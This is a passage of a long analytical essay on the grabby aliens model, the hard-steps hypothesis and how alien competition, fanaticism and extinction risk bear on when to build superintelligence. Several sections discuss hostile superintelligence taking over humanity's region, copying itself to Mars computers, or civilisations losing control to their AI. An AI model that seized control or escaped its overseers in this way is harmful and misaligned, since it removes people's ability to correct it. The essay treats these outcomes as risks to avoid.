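*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that our evolution may have involved no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it was unlikely. The gaps between them are also fairly even, averaging 0.84 billion years, as Carter's idea predicts.

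Something can look unique because the other examples have disappeared. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic machinery from an ancient merger between a cell and a bacterium, and biologists long thought this kind of merger had happened only once. They later recognised that a group of amoebae, with only three known species, had separately begun a similar merger 90 to 140 million years ago. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

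The first occurrence of an evolutionary transition can also prevent a second. Once one kind of bacterium could make oxygen, it may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability. The oxygen it released destroyed the conditions in which life first began. A transition could therefore have been quite likely and still have happened only once.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to conditions on Earth. People can live permanently only where there is at least about 53 per cent as much oxygen as at sea level today. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history so far, so low oxygen may have delayed our evolution.

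Waiting of this kind doesn't by itself refute the grabby model, because its formula allows for fixed delays. But delays reduce the number of hard steps we can infer from Earth's history. If three billion of Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years were unavoidable waiting, the 1.1 billion habitable years still ahead would suggest about one hard step instead of four. Humanity would then look much less early, at least if planets seldom stay habitable for much longer than Earth.

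Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model, and propose a test. Telescopes are beginning to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If the origin of life was a hard step, hardly any of these atmospheres should show signs of life. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was the hard step, many should show signs of simple life but very few should contain much oxygen. If there were no hard steps, oxygen should be common on planets that are old enough.

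If intelligence can evolve without hard steps, the empty sky is harder to explain, as Hanson argues in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. He is replying to Kipping, who thinks intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours given a few billion years. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so unless planets like ours are extraordinarily rare, it should contain a vast number of civilisations. Given the empty sky, practically none of them could have expanded visibly. That would remove Hanson's reason for expecting a race, but it would also put the Great Filter ahead of us.

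### Other explanations for our early date

Kipping's simpler explanation is that planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can't produce creatures like us. Such planets orbit so close to their star that one side may always face it, and flares could strip away their atmospheres. If only stars roughly like the Sun can support civilisations, most civilisations must arise fairly early, and we don't need a deadline to explain why we arose when we did.

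Hanson and colleagues reply that small stars are so numerous and last so long that it isn't enough for them to be less suitable. The planets around them would have to be almost completely unable to produce civilisations. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where most of these problems would matter much less. But nobody knows whether a technological civilisation could arise on an ocean world, so Kipping's explanation remains a serious alternative.

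Kipping also objects that if aliens always expand at nearly the speed of light, no experiment could disprove the theory. Hanson answers that engineers can work out how fast ships could travel, and that we will eventually learn our own top speed. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) suggests that astronomers look for evidence in very distant regions, since the model puts the filled parts of the universe far from us. If grabby civilisations change their galaxies too subtly for us to have noticed, they might also expand more slowly. Hanson and colleagues predict that the edges of their territories would then form long arcs across the sky.

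A letter writer in the journal *Inference* questions whether "advanced life" is a real category. The term excludes chimpanzees and all our other relatives, so the writer argues that it describes a single species. If evolution elsewhere never produces such life, it makes no sense to ask whether humanity is early compared with others. Kipping kept his model of self-copying swarms simple and left out hard steps, partly because critics can use one doubtful assumption to dismiss a whole theory.

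### Who are we early compared with?

The argument from our early date uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), so it depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that the same reasoning counts against grabby civilisations. If they fill the universe, nearly all observers should belong to one of them, and it is surprising that we don't. We could leave their members out of the comparison because we know we aren't among them, but the same reason would exclude observers who live near red dwarfs, and that would remove the original puzzle.

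Barta considers several ways to avoid this problem. For example, grabby civilisations might consist of machines that aren't conscious, or they might spread without creating many observers. Each makes the theory depend on another unproven assumption.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook tested how much the choice of rule matters. Cook kept the expanding civilisations but treated the number of hard steps, the habitability of small stars, the speed of expansion and other inputs as uncertain. The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe, for three starting opinions about hard steps.

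| Rule | Few hard steps expected | Middle case | Many hard steps expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, leaving out members of grabby civilisations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, including them | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours crowded universes, makes rivals almost certain. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the version of SSA in the second row, but Cook uses the same version and finds that we are probably alone. This is mainly because Cook allows that small stars may be uninhabitable, which would explain our early date. Someone who is certain that small stars can support civilisations should expect rivals under SSA as well.

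Cook also suspects an error in the original argument. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that last about five billion years, but then compare humanity with civilisations on planets of every kind. If they considered all planets in both steps, our appearance on such a short-lived planet would be strong evidence that there were few hard steps or that no planet stays habitable for very long. In either case, humanity would not be especially early.

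In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that this largely repeats a point from the paper. Without a deadline, our date requires few hard steps or short-lived planets, but a deadline explains the date equally well. Hanson adds that Cook's starting assumptions favour the explanation without a deadline. They set the typical limit on how long a planet can stay habitable at about 10 billion years, although the typical planet lasts about 5,000 billion.

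That figure includes planets that may never be habitable, so it doesn't settle how long habitable ones last. When Cook raised the typical limit to 500 billion years, the probability that we are alone fell to about 58 per cent, still above half. Our early appearance is therefore strong evidence of rivals only for someone already fairly sure that small stars can support civilisations.

Even under SIA, rivals are unlikely to be close. In the simulated universe that best fits our observations, a region the size of the observable universe eventually produces about 7,000 grabby civilisations. Such civilisations already hold 22 per cent of the region. If none is visible yet, the chance that light from one will reach Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million.

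### What is a year's head start worth?

If the model is right and rivals are on their way, a simplified calculation that ignores the expansion of space shows how much we would lose by delaying. Suppose humanity expands in every direction at speed u, rivals approach from all sides at the same speed, and the two fronts meet T years after we set out. If each side keeps what it has settled, humanity ends up with a sphere of radius uT.

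If we start a year later, the rivals spend that year advancing while we stand still. The gap between the fronts is then u light years narrower than it would otherwise have been, with u as a fraction of light speed. Since both sides close it at the same speed, the border moves towards us by half a year's travel, u/2. The radius of our territory shrinks by the fraction 1/(2T). Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the fraction of our territory lost for each year of delay is

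3 / (2T).

The speed cancels out, so the result depends only on how soon the fronts meet. Real borders would be uneven, which would change the figure somewhat but not by a factor of ten. The table's last column gives the delay that would be worthwhile, on the total view, if the delay lowered existential risk by one percentage point and background risk were zero.

| Time until the fronts meet | Territory lost per year of delay | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
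|---|---|---|
| 2 billion years | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 million years |
| 1 billion years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 million years |
| 200 million years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 million years |
| 19 million years | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 130,000 years |
| 6 million years | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40,000 years |
| 1,500 years | 0.001 | 10 years |

The first three rows cover the range that Hanson and colleagues consider likely. In a race, each year of delay loses between four and forty times as large a fraction of the future as it would from the expansion of space alone (k, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year). But a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year is more than 100,000 times as large as the loss in the third row. In the earlier illustration of launch timing, a race in which civilisations meet in 200 million years would shorten the best wait of 23 years by about 40 minutes.

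The fraction is larger because humanity's territory is smaller. If the fronts met after a billion years at half the speed of light, humanity would hold about a million average galaxies and lose about 160,000 stars to a year's delay. Without rivals, the expansion of space would put thousands of times as many stars out of reach each year.

The model gives a much better reason to expand eventually than to expand soon. If humanity never left the solar system, the nearest rivals would arrive in roughly twice the meeting time, or 400 million to 4 billion years, and humanity would have no galaxies. If humanity delayed expansion by a hundred years, it would lose less than a millionth of its territory.

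### Could the nearest rival be much closer?

The simulations occasionally put a rival much closer than usual. With expansion at half the speed of light and n = 6, we meet a rival within 19 million years in one case in a hundred. At three-quarters of light speed and n = 12, we meet one within 6 million years in one case in a hundred. Even then, a year's delay loses about a quarter of a millionth of our territory. That is less than the extinction risk suggested by the typical lifespan of a species, which is about one in a million a year.

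The fronts would have to meet in about 1,500 years for the loss to equal a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. If the fronts move at half the speed of light, the rivals' front would now be 1,500 light years away, well inside our own galaxy. We could already see where they came from unless they had set out within the past 3,000 years. So two civilisations in a galaxy more than ten billion years old would have to begin expanding within about 3,000 years of each other.

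Rivals with ships too small for us to detect could have started earlier, but to be in a race with us they would need to have started at nearly the same time. At half the speed of light, a civilisation could spread across the Milky Way in about 200,000 years. One that set out a million years ago would already be here, and one that sets out a million years from now would find the galaxy taken if we began expanding today. If life on Earth and on nearby planets had a common origin, their civilisations might appear at more similar times, but their evolution would still have had to match the pace of ours to within about 0.005 per cent over four billion years.

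### What if the winner takes everything?

Assuming a peaceful border might be too optimistic. Cook considers a future in which all the grabby civilisations within reach fight for the whole region. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to the territory it holds, and the losers get nothing. Even then, a year's delay reduces our territory, and so our chance of winning, by only a few parts in a billion if the fronts meet after hundreds of millions of years.

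Even if the oldest civilisation always won, a year's delay would change the result only if a rival had started within a year of us. In the slower of the two simulated scenarios, the middle half of all starting dates spans about six billion years, so the chance that any particular rival started in a given year is about one in 12 billion. With a dozen rivals, a year's delay would reduce our chance of being the oldest by roughly one part in a billion.

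The possibility of war also gives people a reason to choose carefully the values and commitments they build into a superintelligence. Cook thinks humanity may hand control of its future to such a system, perhaps with no chance to change its aims later. A system designed to cooperate could avoid a war in which every side but one loses everything. If the fronts were going to meet in 200 million years, spending ten more years on that design would lose us less than one part in ten million of our territory.

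### Could faster ships overtake slower ones?

Leaving first helps only if nobody overtakes you. If one ship travels at 50 per cent of light speed and another leaves ten years later at 51 per cent, the second catches up about 510 years after the first departed, 255 light years from home. For distant galaxies, speed therefore matters far more than a small difference in departure dates.

In the simplified model, if waiting a year lets ships travel faster by one part in T, where T is the number of years until the civilisations meet, the extra speed makes up for the delay. If they meet in a billion years, ships need to be only one part in a billion faster, which is about half a kilometre an hour for a ship travelling at half the speed of light.

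Humanity could send slow ships first and faster ones later. The date that matters for the border is when the fastest ships leave. Superintelligence might bring that date forward by helping to design those ships, but if it arrives a year earlier and the ships leave a year earlier, the gain is the year already counted in the table.

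## Does it matter whether anyone else would use the stars?

A galaxy that rivals settle first is a complete loss only if nothing they do there has any value. If they live good lives, less value is lost when humanity arrives late or never arrives.

Hanson argues in *What Is At Stake?* that if grabby civilisations will control all of space within about a billion years, many educated people are wrong to believe that all future value in the universe depends on what humanity does now. Humanity can still affect its descendants' lives until they meet aliens, and after that it can influence a mixture of perhaps hundreds of alien cultures. Hanson therefore wants people to try about as hard to make humanity worth imitating as to keep it alive.

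Hanson thinks we have "maybe a billion years" to become worth imitating. A decade is one part in 100 million of that, so this goal isn't a reason to hurry. A civilisation that built its superintelligence badly to save a decade would probably have less worth imitating.

### How much would others replace?

A reader commenting on Hanson's essay asked how much of the accessible universe aliens would settle even if humanity never expanded. Lukas Finnveden estimated this during a research internship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, by simulating civilisations that spread at 80 per cent of light speed and keep whatever they reach first.

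In Finnveden's model, others have on average already taken 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time human ships arrive. Of the 5 per cent that humanity reaches first, others would eventually settle 64 per cent if humanity stayed at home, and the remaining 36 per cent would stay empty. When Finnveden varied the assumptions, the 64 per cent figure ranged from roughly 50 to 80 per cent.

These averages depend on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours crowded universes, or on a decision theory that leads to the same choices. Maxime Riche, who works on the same problem, cites another estimate that others would recover at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity could have used, but this also depends on a particular decision theory. Someone who rejects these assumptions could reasonably think that nobody else would ever use those resources.

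Under simple assumptions, the possibility that others would use the stars doesn't change how the loss from delay compares with the loss from extinction. Suppose humanity would produce value V in the region it can reach first, and others would produce a × V there if humanity didn't. Extinction then loses (1 − a) × V. If humanity loses a fraction k of the region by waiting a year, and others use that part equally well, the delay loses k × (1 − a) × V. This is k times the loss from extinction, whatever the value of a.

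If a is 0.64, for example, the losses from extinction and from delay are each 36 per cent of what they would be if nobody else came. Because both shrink by the same proportion, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point still justifies a delay of about 55 million years if there is no background risk.

The true ratio probably favours safety slightly more, because a year's delay loses galaxies at the edge of humanity's region, which rivals are most likely to reach. Extinction would also lose the galaxies in the middle, which others would reach much later or not at all.

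### An AI that keeps everyone else out

If a pandemic killed all humans, aliens could still settle our part of the universe. A hostile superintelligence would probably take the region and keep them out. If it produced nothing of value there, the loss would be all of V instead of (1 − a) × V. With a at 0.64, lowering the risk of such a takeover by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 150 million years.

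This also changes the best time to launch. Let b be the yearly background risk, and suppose that background disasters leave the region open to others while a failed launch closes it. If the launch risk shrinks at a steady rate c, developers should launch once it falls to

(1 − a) × b / (b + c).

The table applies this to the earlier illustration, in which the launch risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. It leaves out k, which is too small to matter here.

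| What others would do with our region | a | Best wait | Launch risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 0 | 23 years | 1.0% |
| They settle 64% of it, half as well as we would | 0.32 | 27 years | 0.7% |
| They settle 64% of it, as well as we would | 0.64 | 33 years | 0.4% |
| They settle 84% of it, as well as we would | 0.84 | 41 years | 0.2% |
| They settle 64% of it and do as much harm as we would do good | −0.64 | 18 years | 1.6% |

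In the last row, keeping the aliens out is a benefit, so a pandemic that killed everyone would be worse than a takeover by an AI that did nothing of value. In the other rows with aliens, their existence is a reason to wait longer.

The prospect of others using the stars could even be a reason not to launch superintelligence at all. If humanity never built it and never left Earth, others would still produce a × V, so a launch does good on balance only if its risk is below 1 − a. If others would replace 84 per cent of the value, a launch with a 20 per cent chance of a hostile takeover would be worse on balance than staying on Earth for ever.

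Some AI catastrophes would leave the region open to others. For example, an AI that helped start a nuclear war and was destroyed in it would leave the region as open as a pandemic would.

### Would others do better or worse than we would?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, thinks aliens would be a poor substitute for us. He guesses that a region run by a typical alien species would be better than an empty one but worth far less than one run by humans, even humans without superintelligence. He thinks many aliens might not be conscious, and that perhaps a third of advanced civilisations lose control to their own AI. He expects a hostile AI built on Earth to do worse than aliens, by default filling our region with something worthless.

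If Soares is right, a is small. Setting it at 0.01 would lengthen the best wait in the illustration by about five weeks.

Soares also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a disaster, because humanity would then have about an 80 per cent chance of eventually falling to aliens or to an AI that aliens had made. But Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, and wants developers to wait until they know how to control what they build.

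*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers the more optimistic possibility that other civilisations would claim most of the resources if humanity did not, and would create about as much value with them. If both are true, people who care about the distant future should worry less about extinction in general and more about whether an expanding humanity would have AI that shares its aims. The table also supports this shift in priorities.

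One objection to assuming that all civilisations are about equally good is that humanity's own future has no fixed value. If people could make it much better or much worse, it seems arbitrary to say which version an alien future resembles. Riche replies that this hardly matters while the versions differ by less than about 1 per cent, but accepts that the difference could become large for people who understood the effects of their actions much better, such as those choosing the values of the first superintelligence. The assumption is therefore least reliable for the choice of those values, which is the most important decision here.

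Others might also be wiser than we are. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, sees no reason why our species, with its "troubled history", should understand morality better than much older and more intelligent beings. If they would use the galaxies better than we would, a would be greater than 1. Humanity's expansion would then make the universe worse, so starting later would be better. Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, and suggests that humanity should build a superintelligence that respects what such beings want.

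### What would the neighbours want?

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over existence as a whole. They might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Most of them would be too far away for us ever to reach.

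These beings might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom argues that we could have moral reasons to follow such norms, just as a guest has a reason to follow the rules of someone else's house. We could also have selfish reasons. A civilisation that can't reach us might still predict how we will behave, and base its treatment of things we care about elsewhere on that prediction. Our descendants might also meet some of these beings one day.

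Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on getting its own way. The host may want us to build one, because a superintelligence could work out the norms far better than we can and would be better able to act on them.

Bostrom argues in one section of the paper that the host might favour building superintelligence soon, because a delay could become permanent. He thinks this is more likely with a worldwide ban than with a voluntary pause by the leading developer. A temporary delay would matter little in this argument, since the host would hardly notice a century.

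Timing could also affect what kind of superintelligence humanity builds, but Bostrom can't tell whether the host would prefer the result of starting early or late. If a delay doesn't make permanent failure much more likely, the host may want us to learn to control AI first. An uncontrolled AI might seek unlimited resources, while human wishes are comparatively easy to satisfy. Most people, for example, would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

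So the cosmic host gives us a reason to avoid a permanent ban, but we already had that reason. In the earlier illustration, a planned 23-year wait stopped being worthwhile once it had more than about a 7 per cent chance of becoming permanent. That limit should be somewhat lower if the host also loses something when humanity never builds superintelligence. It should be higher if the host can settle our region without our help, because a permanent ban would then cause a smaller loss.

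*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens want and whether they would come to think alike. Nobody has observed a cosmic norm. We can as easily imagine a host that dislikes reckless newcomers and wants us to slow down as one that is impatient for us to arrive.

### What if we are alone?

Musk worries that humans may be alone in the universe. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he called humans "the only tiny candle of consciousness in an abyss of darkness" and said that a complete absence of aliens would be the most frightening explanation for why we have detected none. At Davos in January 2026, according to a transcript in The Singju Post, he described consciousness as "precarious and delicate" and said his companies aim to extend it beyond Earth. His fear is reasonable, given Sandberg, Drexler and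 Ord's findings on how rare civilisations may be.

If we are alone, a is zero in the algebra, and extinction loses everything because nobody else will ever use the stars. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which should stay habitable for about a billion years, but a hostile AI would probably prevent that.

This is a strong reason for care, and it is why Garrett wants regulation. Bostrom's and Ord's comparisons of delay with extinction already count any galaxy humanity fails to reach as wasted, so their conclusion that safety matters more than haste doesn't change if we are alone. Being alone makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. It also removes two reasons to hurry, because nobody else could claim the galaxies first or attack us.

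Someone who isn't sure whether we are alone should often give extra weight in their decisions to the possibility that we are. If the grabby aliens model is right, humanity can get at most about one in 1,300 of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, so on the total view much less depends on what we do. The self-indication assumption (SIA) can cancel this effect, because it gives more weight to universes with more civilisations in our position.

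### Does physics tell us to hurry?

Effective accelerationists have another argument for speed, which doesn't depend on whether anyone else exists. The physicist Guillaume Verdon and other founders of the movement draw on a theory from thermodynamics that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to organise itself in ways that use up more of that energy. They see life and intelligence as products of this tendency, and want civilisation to continue it by capturing as much energy as it can. They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use as much energy as a planet, a star or a galaxy provides.

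Musk made a similar case for expansion in a speech to xAI staff, quoted in Gizmodo's *We'll find the remnants of ancient alien civilizations*. He said that a millionth of the Sun's energy would be roughly a million times what civilisation uses now, though the correct figure is closer to 20 million. A millionth of the Sun's energy is also about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so he is right that people could use that much only by going into space. But the Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so this is a reason to go eventually.

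Even if matter does tend to use up energy, that doesn't mean people should help it do so. Gravity pulls everything downwards, but that is no reason to demolish buildings. Accelerationists have no need to persuade anyone if the tendency is irresistible, and if people can resist it, they need some other reason to go along with it.

The tendency is also no guide to whether a future is good or terrible. A hostile AI that enclosed every star to make paperclips would use as much energy, and rank as high on the Kardashev scale, as a flourishing civilisation that enclosed every star. Someone who wanted to use up as much energy as possible might prefer to turn stars into black holes. Entropy is the usual measure of how thoroughly energy has become unusable, and a black hole with the mass of the Sun has more than 10¹⁸ times the Sun's entropy.

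A more sensible version of the argument values energy for what people can do with it. This is the same as the argument from unused stars, and a year's delay still loses only a tiny fraction of the total. A high rank on the Kardashev scale may even reflect the wrong behaviour. If Sandberg and colleagues are right that energy will support far more computation once the universe has cooled, a civilisation that wanted to think as much as possible would save most of its energy and rank low for a very long time.

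### Would leaving Earth keep the candle alight?

Musk's concern for consciousness is a better argument than the one from thermodynamics, because it gives a reason to care what happens. It becomes an argument for speed if the chance to leave Earth might not last. A war or an economic collapse could end the ability to build large rockets, and everyone would then still be on one planet when a later disaster struck.

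Settlements elsewhere would help against some dangers more than others. Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026) reports that Musk listed a natural catastrophe, a world war and runaway AI as threats to humanity's survival, and proposed storing human knowledge on the Moon and Mars. A self-sufficient town on Mars could survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth. It would also have some protection from pandemics, because infected passengers would usually fall ill during the journey, which takes more than six months. But a store of knowledge wouldn't preserve consciousness unless somebody was left to use it, and a town that depended on supplies from Earth would die out soon after they stopped.

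Distance would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence. It could send copies of itself to computers on Mars by radio in less than half an hour, or build its own ships. The Moon is about a second away by radio and three days by rocket. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* reports that SpaceX now plans to build a city there before building one on Mars, and that Musk thinks the lunar city is possible within a decade.

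Settlement and superintelligence are also separate projects, even though Musk has put them in the same company. People can build rockets, habitats and farms without superintelligence, and many of the dangers a town on Mars would protect against are unrelated to AI. Someone who mainly wanted a refuge for humanity could therefore support settling Mars quickly and building superintelligence slowly.

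Superintelligence might make such a refuge possible sooner. Suppose it brought a self-sufficient settlement forward by ten years, and the settlement would survive half of the disasters that would otherwise end humanity. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, having the settlement ten years sooner would lower existential risk by about half a percentage point. In the earlier illustration, launching superintelligence ten years sooner raises the launch risk by 6.3 percentage points. Even if superintelligence removed all other dangers during those ten years, the benefit would be only about one percentage point.

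Musk doesn't necessarily expect humans themselves to spread beyond Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he thinks humanity could count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still worries about AI safety. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Fortune, when he merged SpaceX with xAI, he described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" and expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

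Machines would preserve consciousness only if they were conscious themselves, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Soares thinks that hardly any of the superintelligences people might build by accident would be. If he is right, rushing to build superintelligence could fill the galaxies with machines and leave no consciousness anywhere. Researchers might need decades to learn how to tell, and the expansion of space would put about three galaxies out of reach each year in the meantime.

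## How much should a small chance of an enormous outcome count?

Expected value has a weakness that affects every cosmic argument. If an outcome is big enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do it. The promise is then worth 100 happy days on average, and the money in the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had thought the chance was even smaller, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

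Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with figures from research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub claims that if Pascal's descendant buys him a pint, the money will help keep open a brewery that is also developing the only vaccine against a coming plague. The descendant puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. But about ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the pint saves ten lives on average. He objects that humanity will probably die of something else first, but even if he is 99 per cent sure of that, the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average.

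The argument from unused stars can work the same way. The expansion of space puts thousands of stars out of reach every second. If each could support ten billion people, a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting settlement one second sooner would add at least ten lives on average. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweigh any certain moderate good.

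### Can we refuse the bet?

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to ignore such long shots consistently, as most people would like to. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He keeps offering swaps, each multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap looks worth taking. After 50,000 of them, your ticket promises a number of years with 50,001 digits, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

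You could accept the final ticket as the best one, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You could refuse one of the swaps, which they call timidity. Or you could say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. That avoids both extremes, but then you can't rank your options by comparing them in pairs.

Someone who refuses a swap must believe that, at that point, no increase in the reward could make up for a tiny fall in its probability. The most natural explanation is that value has an upper limit. Suppose ten billion years of happy life comes very close to that limit, and you are offered a choice of two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Because ten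 billion years is already so close to the limit, the extra happy years could count for less than the extra second of misery, so you would choose the first bet.

Another way to refuse is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely, and it would be absurd to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the possible outcomes. It still gives strange results near the threshold, where a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives can be no better than a very slightly larger chance of creating one.

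Accepting fanaticism has its own problems. A fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were fanatics, they might still spend nearly all their resources looking for it, when they could have used them to build a utopia.

### The case for fanaticism

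Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that we should accept the bet. He asks whether you should spend $2,000 on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but points out that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

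His most striking argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Nobody knows how much good and bad happened there, and nothing you do now can change it. If your uncertainty about it is wide enough, and of the right kind, then including it in the world's total value makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to bring the total above any given level. That is a very strong reason to take the long shot. But if you reject fanaticism, you would have to take it while knowing that if you learned exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, you would conclude that the long shot was no better, whatever you had learned.

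The argument works only if the uncertainty is enormous. In Wilkinson's main example, its width has to be at least the value of the safe option divided by the probability of the long shot. With one life at stake and a one-in-a-trillion chance, that means uncertainty on the scale of a trillion lives. Uncertainty about the Indus Valley couldn't be that large, but uncertainty about how many other planets have inhabitants might be. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the argument in detail, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a related version against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

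### When the size of the future cancels out

People can choose between speed and safety without settling this dispute, because on the total view a larger future increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. If a government can lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point, the probabilities involved also aren't tiny.

The size of the cosmic future matters when someone compares that future with a separate good. For example, a billion dollars spent on bed nets could save about 200,000 people from malaria. Whether the money would do more good in AI safety depends on how large the future is and on whether we should accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any smaller good that is certain.

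The cancelling also fails if an argument for speed applies only in a world with an unusually large future. Without evidence for it, such an argument shouldn't change when we build superintelligence, because we can just as easily imagine an opposite argument for waiting. Someone might imagine a one-in-a-trillion chance that new physics will let us create galaxies without limit, but only if we start within ten years. A big enough prize would outweigh every ordinary risk of hurrying, but it could just as well go only to civilisations that wait ten years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a flourishing, long-lasting civilisation would be in the best position to find an infinite reward if there is one, which gives even a fanatic a good reason to put survival first.

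Putting an upper limit on value strengthens the case for safety. Suppose that a future with n galaxies is worth n / (n + 1 million), so that a million galaxies are worth half the maximum. Losing three galaxies out of 20 billion then lowers the value of the future by about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is some 20,000 times less than the share of galaxies lost, while extinction would still lose almost all of the maximum value.

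This assumes that only our own future counts towards the limit. If happy aliens had already brought the universe close to the limit, extinction and delay would both matter very little, and the ratio between them would return to roughly its earlier value. Helping the world's poorest people would also matter very little, which Beckstead and Thomas consider a serious objection to such limits.

### Does the danger ever end?

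The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the stakes are astronomical in the first place. In *High risk, low reward*, he considers a world in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r.

If the risk is 20 per cent every century, close to several well-known estimates for this one, the future is worth only four centuries. Removing all risk for the next hundred years would add just one more, because the risk would then return to 20 per cent.

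The result changes if later centuries are worth more than ours. The table gives the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its current level.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
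| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row applies to a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction. Even in that case, people who think the danger is high and permanent should value safety far less than people who think the danger is low.

Thorstad concludes that anyone who believes both that the danger is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also believe that it will soon fall and stay low. The same cut would be worth 16 centuries if the danger fell to 0.1 per cent per century after two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if that fall took 50 centuries.

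He doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Greater international unity would help, but a world government would protect at most 20 times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, so it would have at most 20 times the reason to reduce risk. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires a 200-fold reduction. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could push them towards it.

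Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI ends the danger, which many people on both sides of this debate expect. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two centuries, the same cut in this century's risk is worth about 160 centuries, assuming no growth in value. A 1 per cent chance is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

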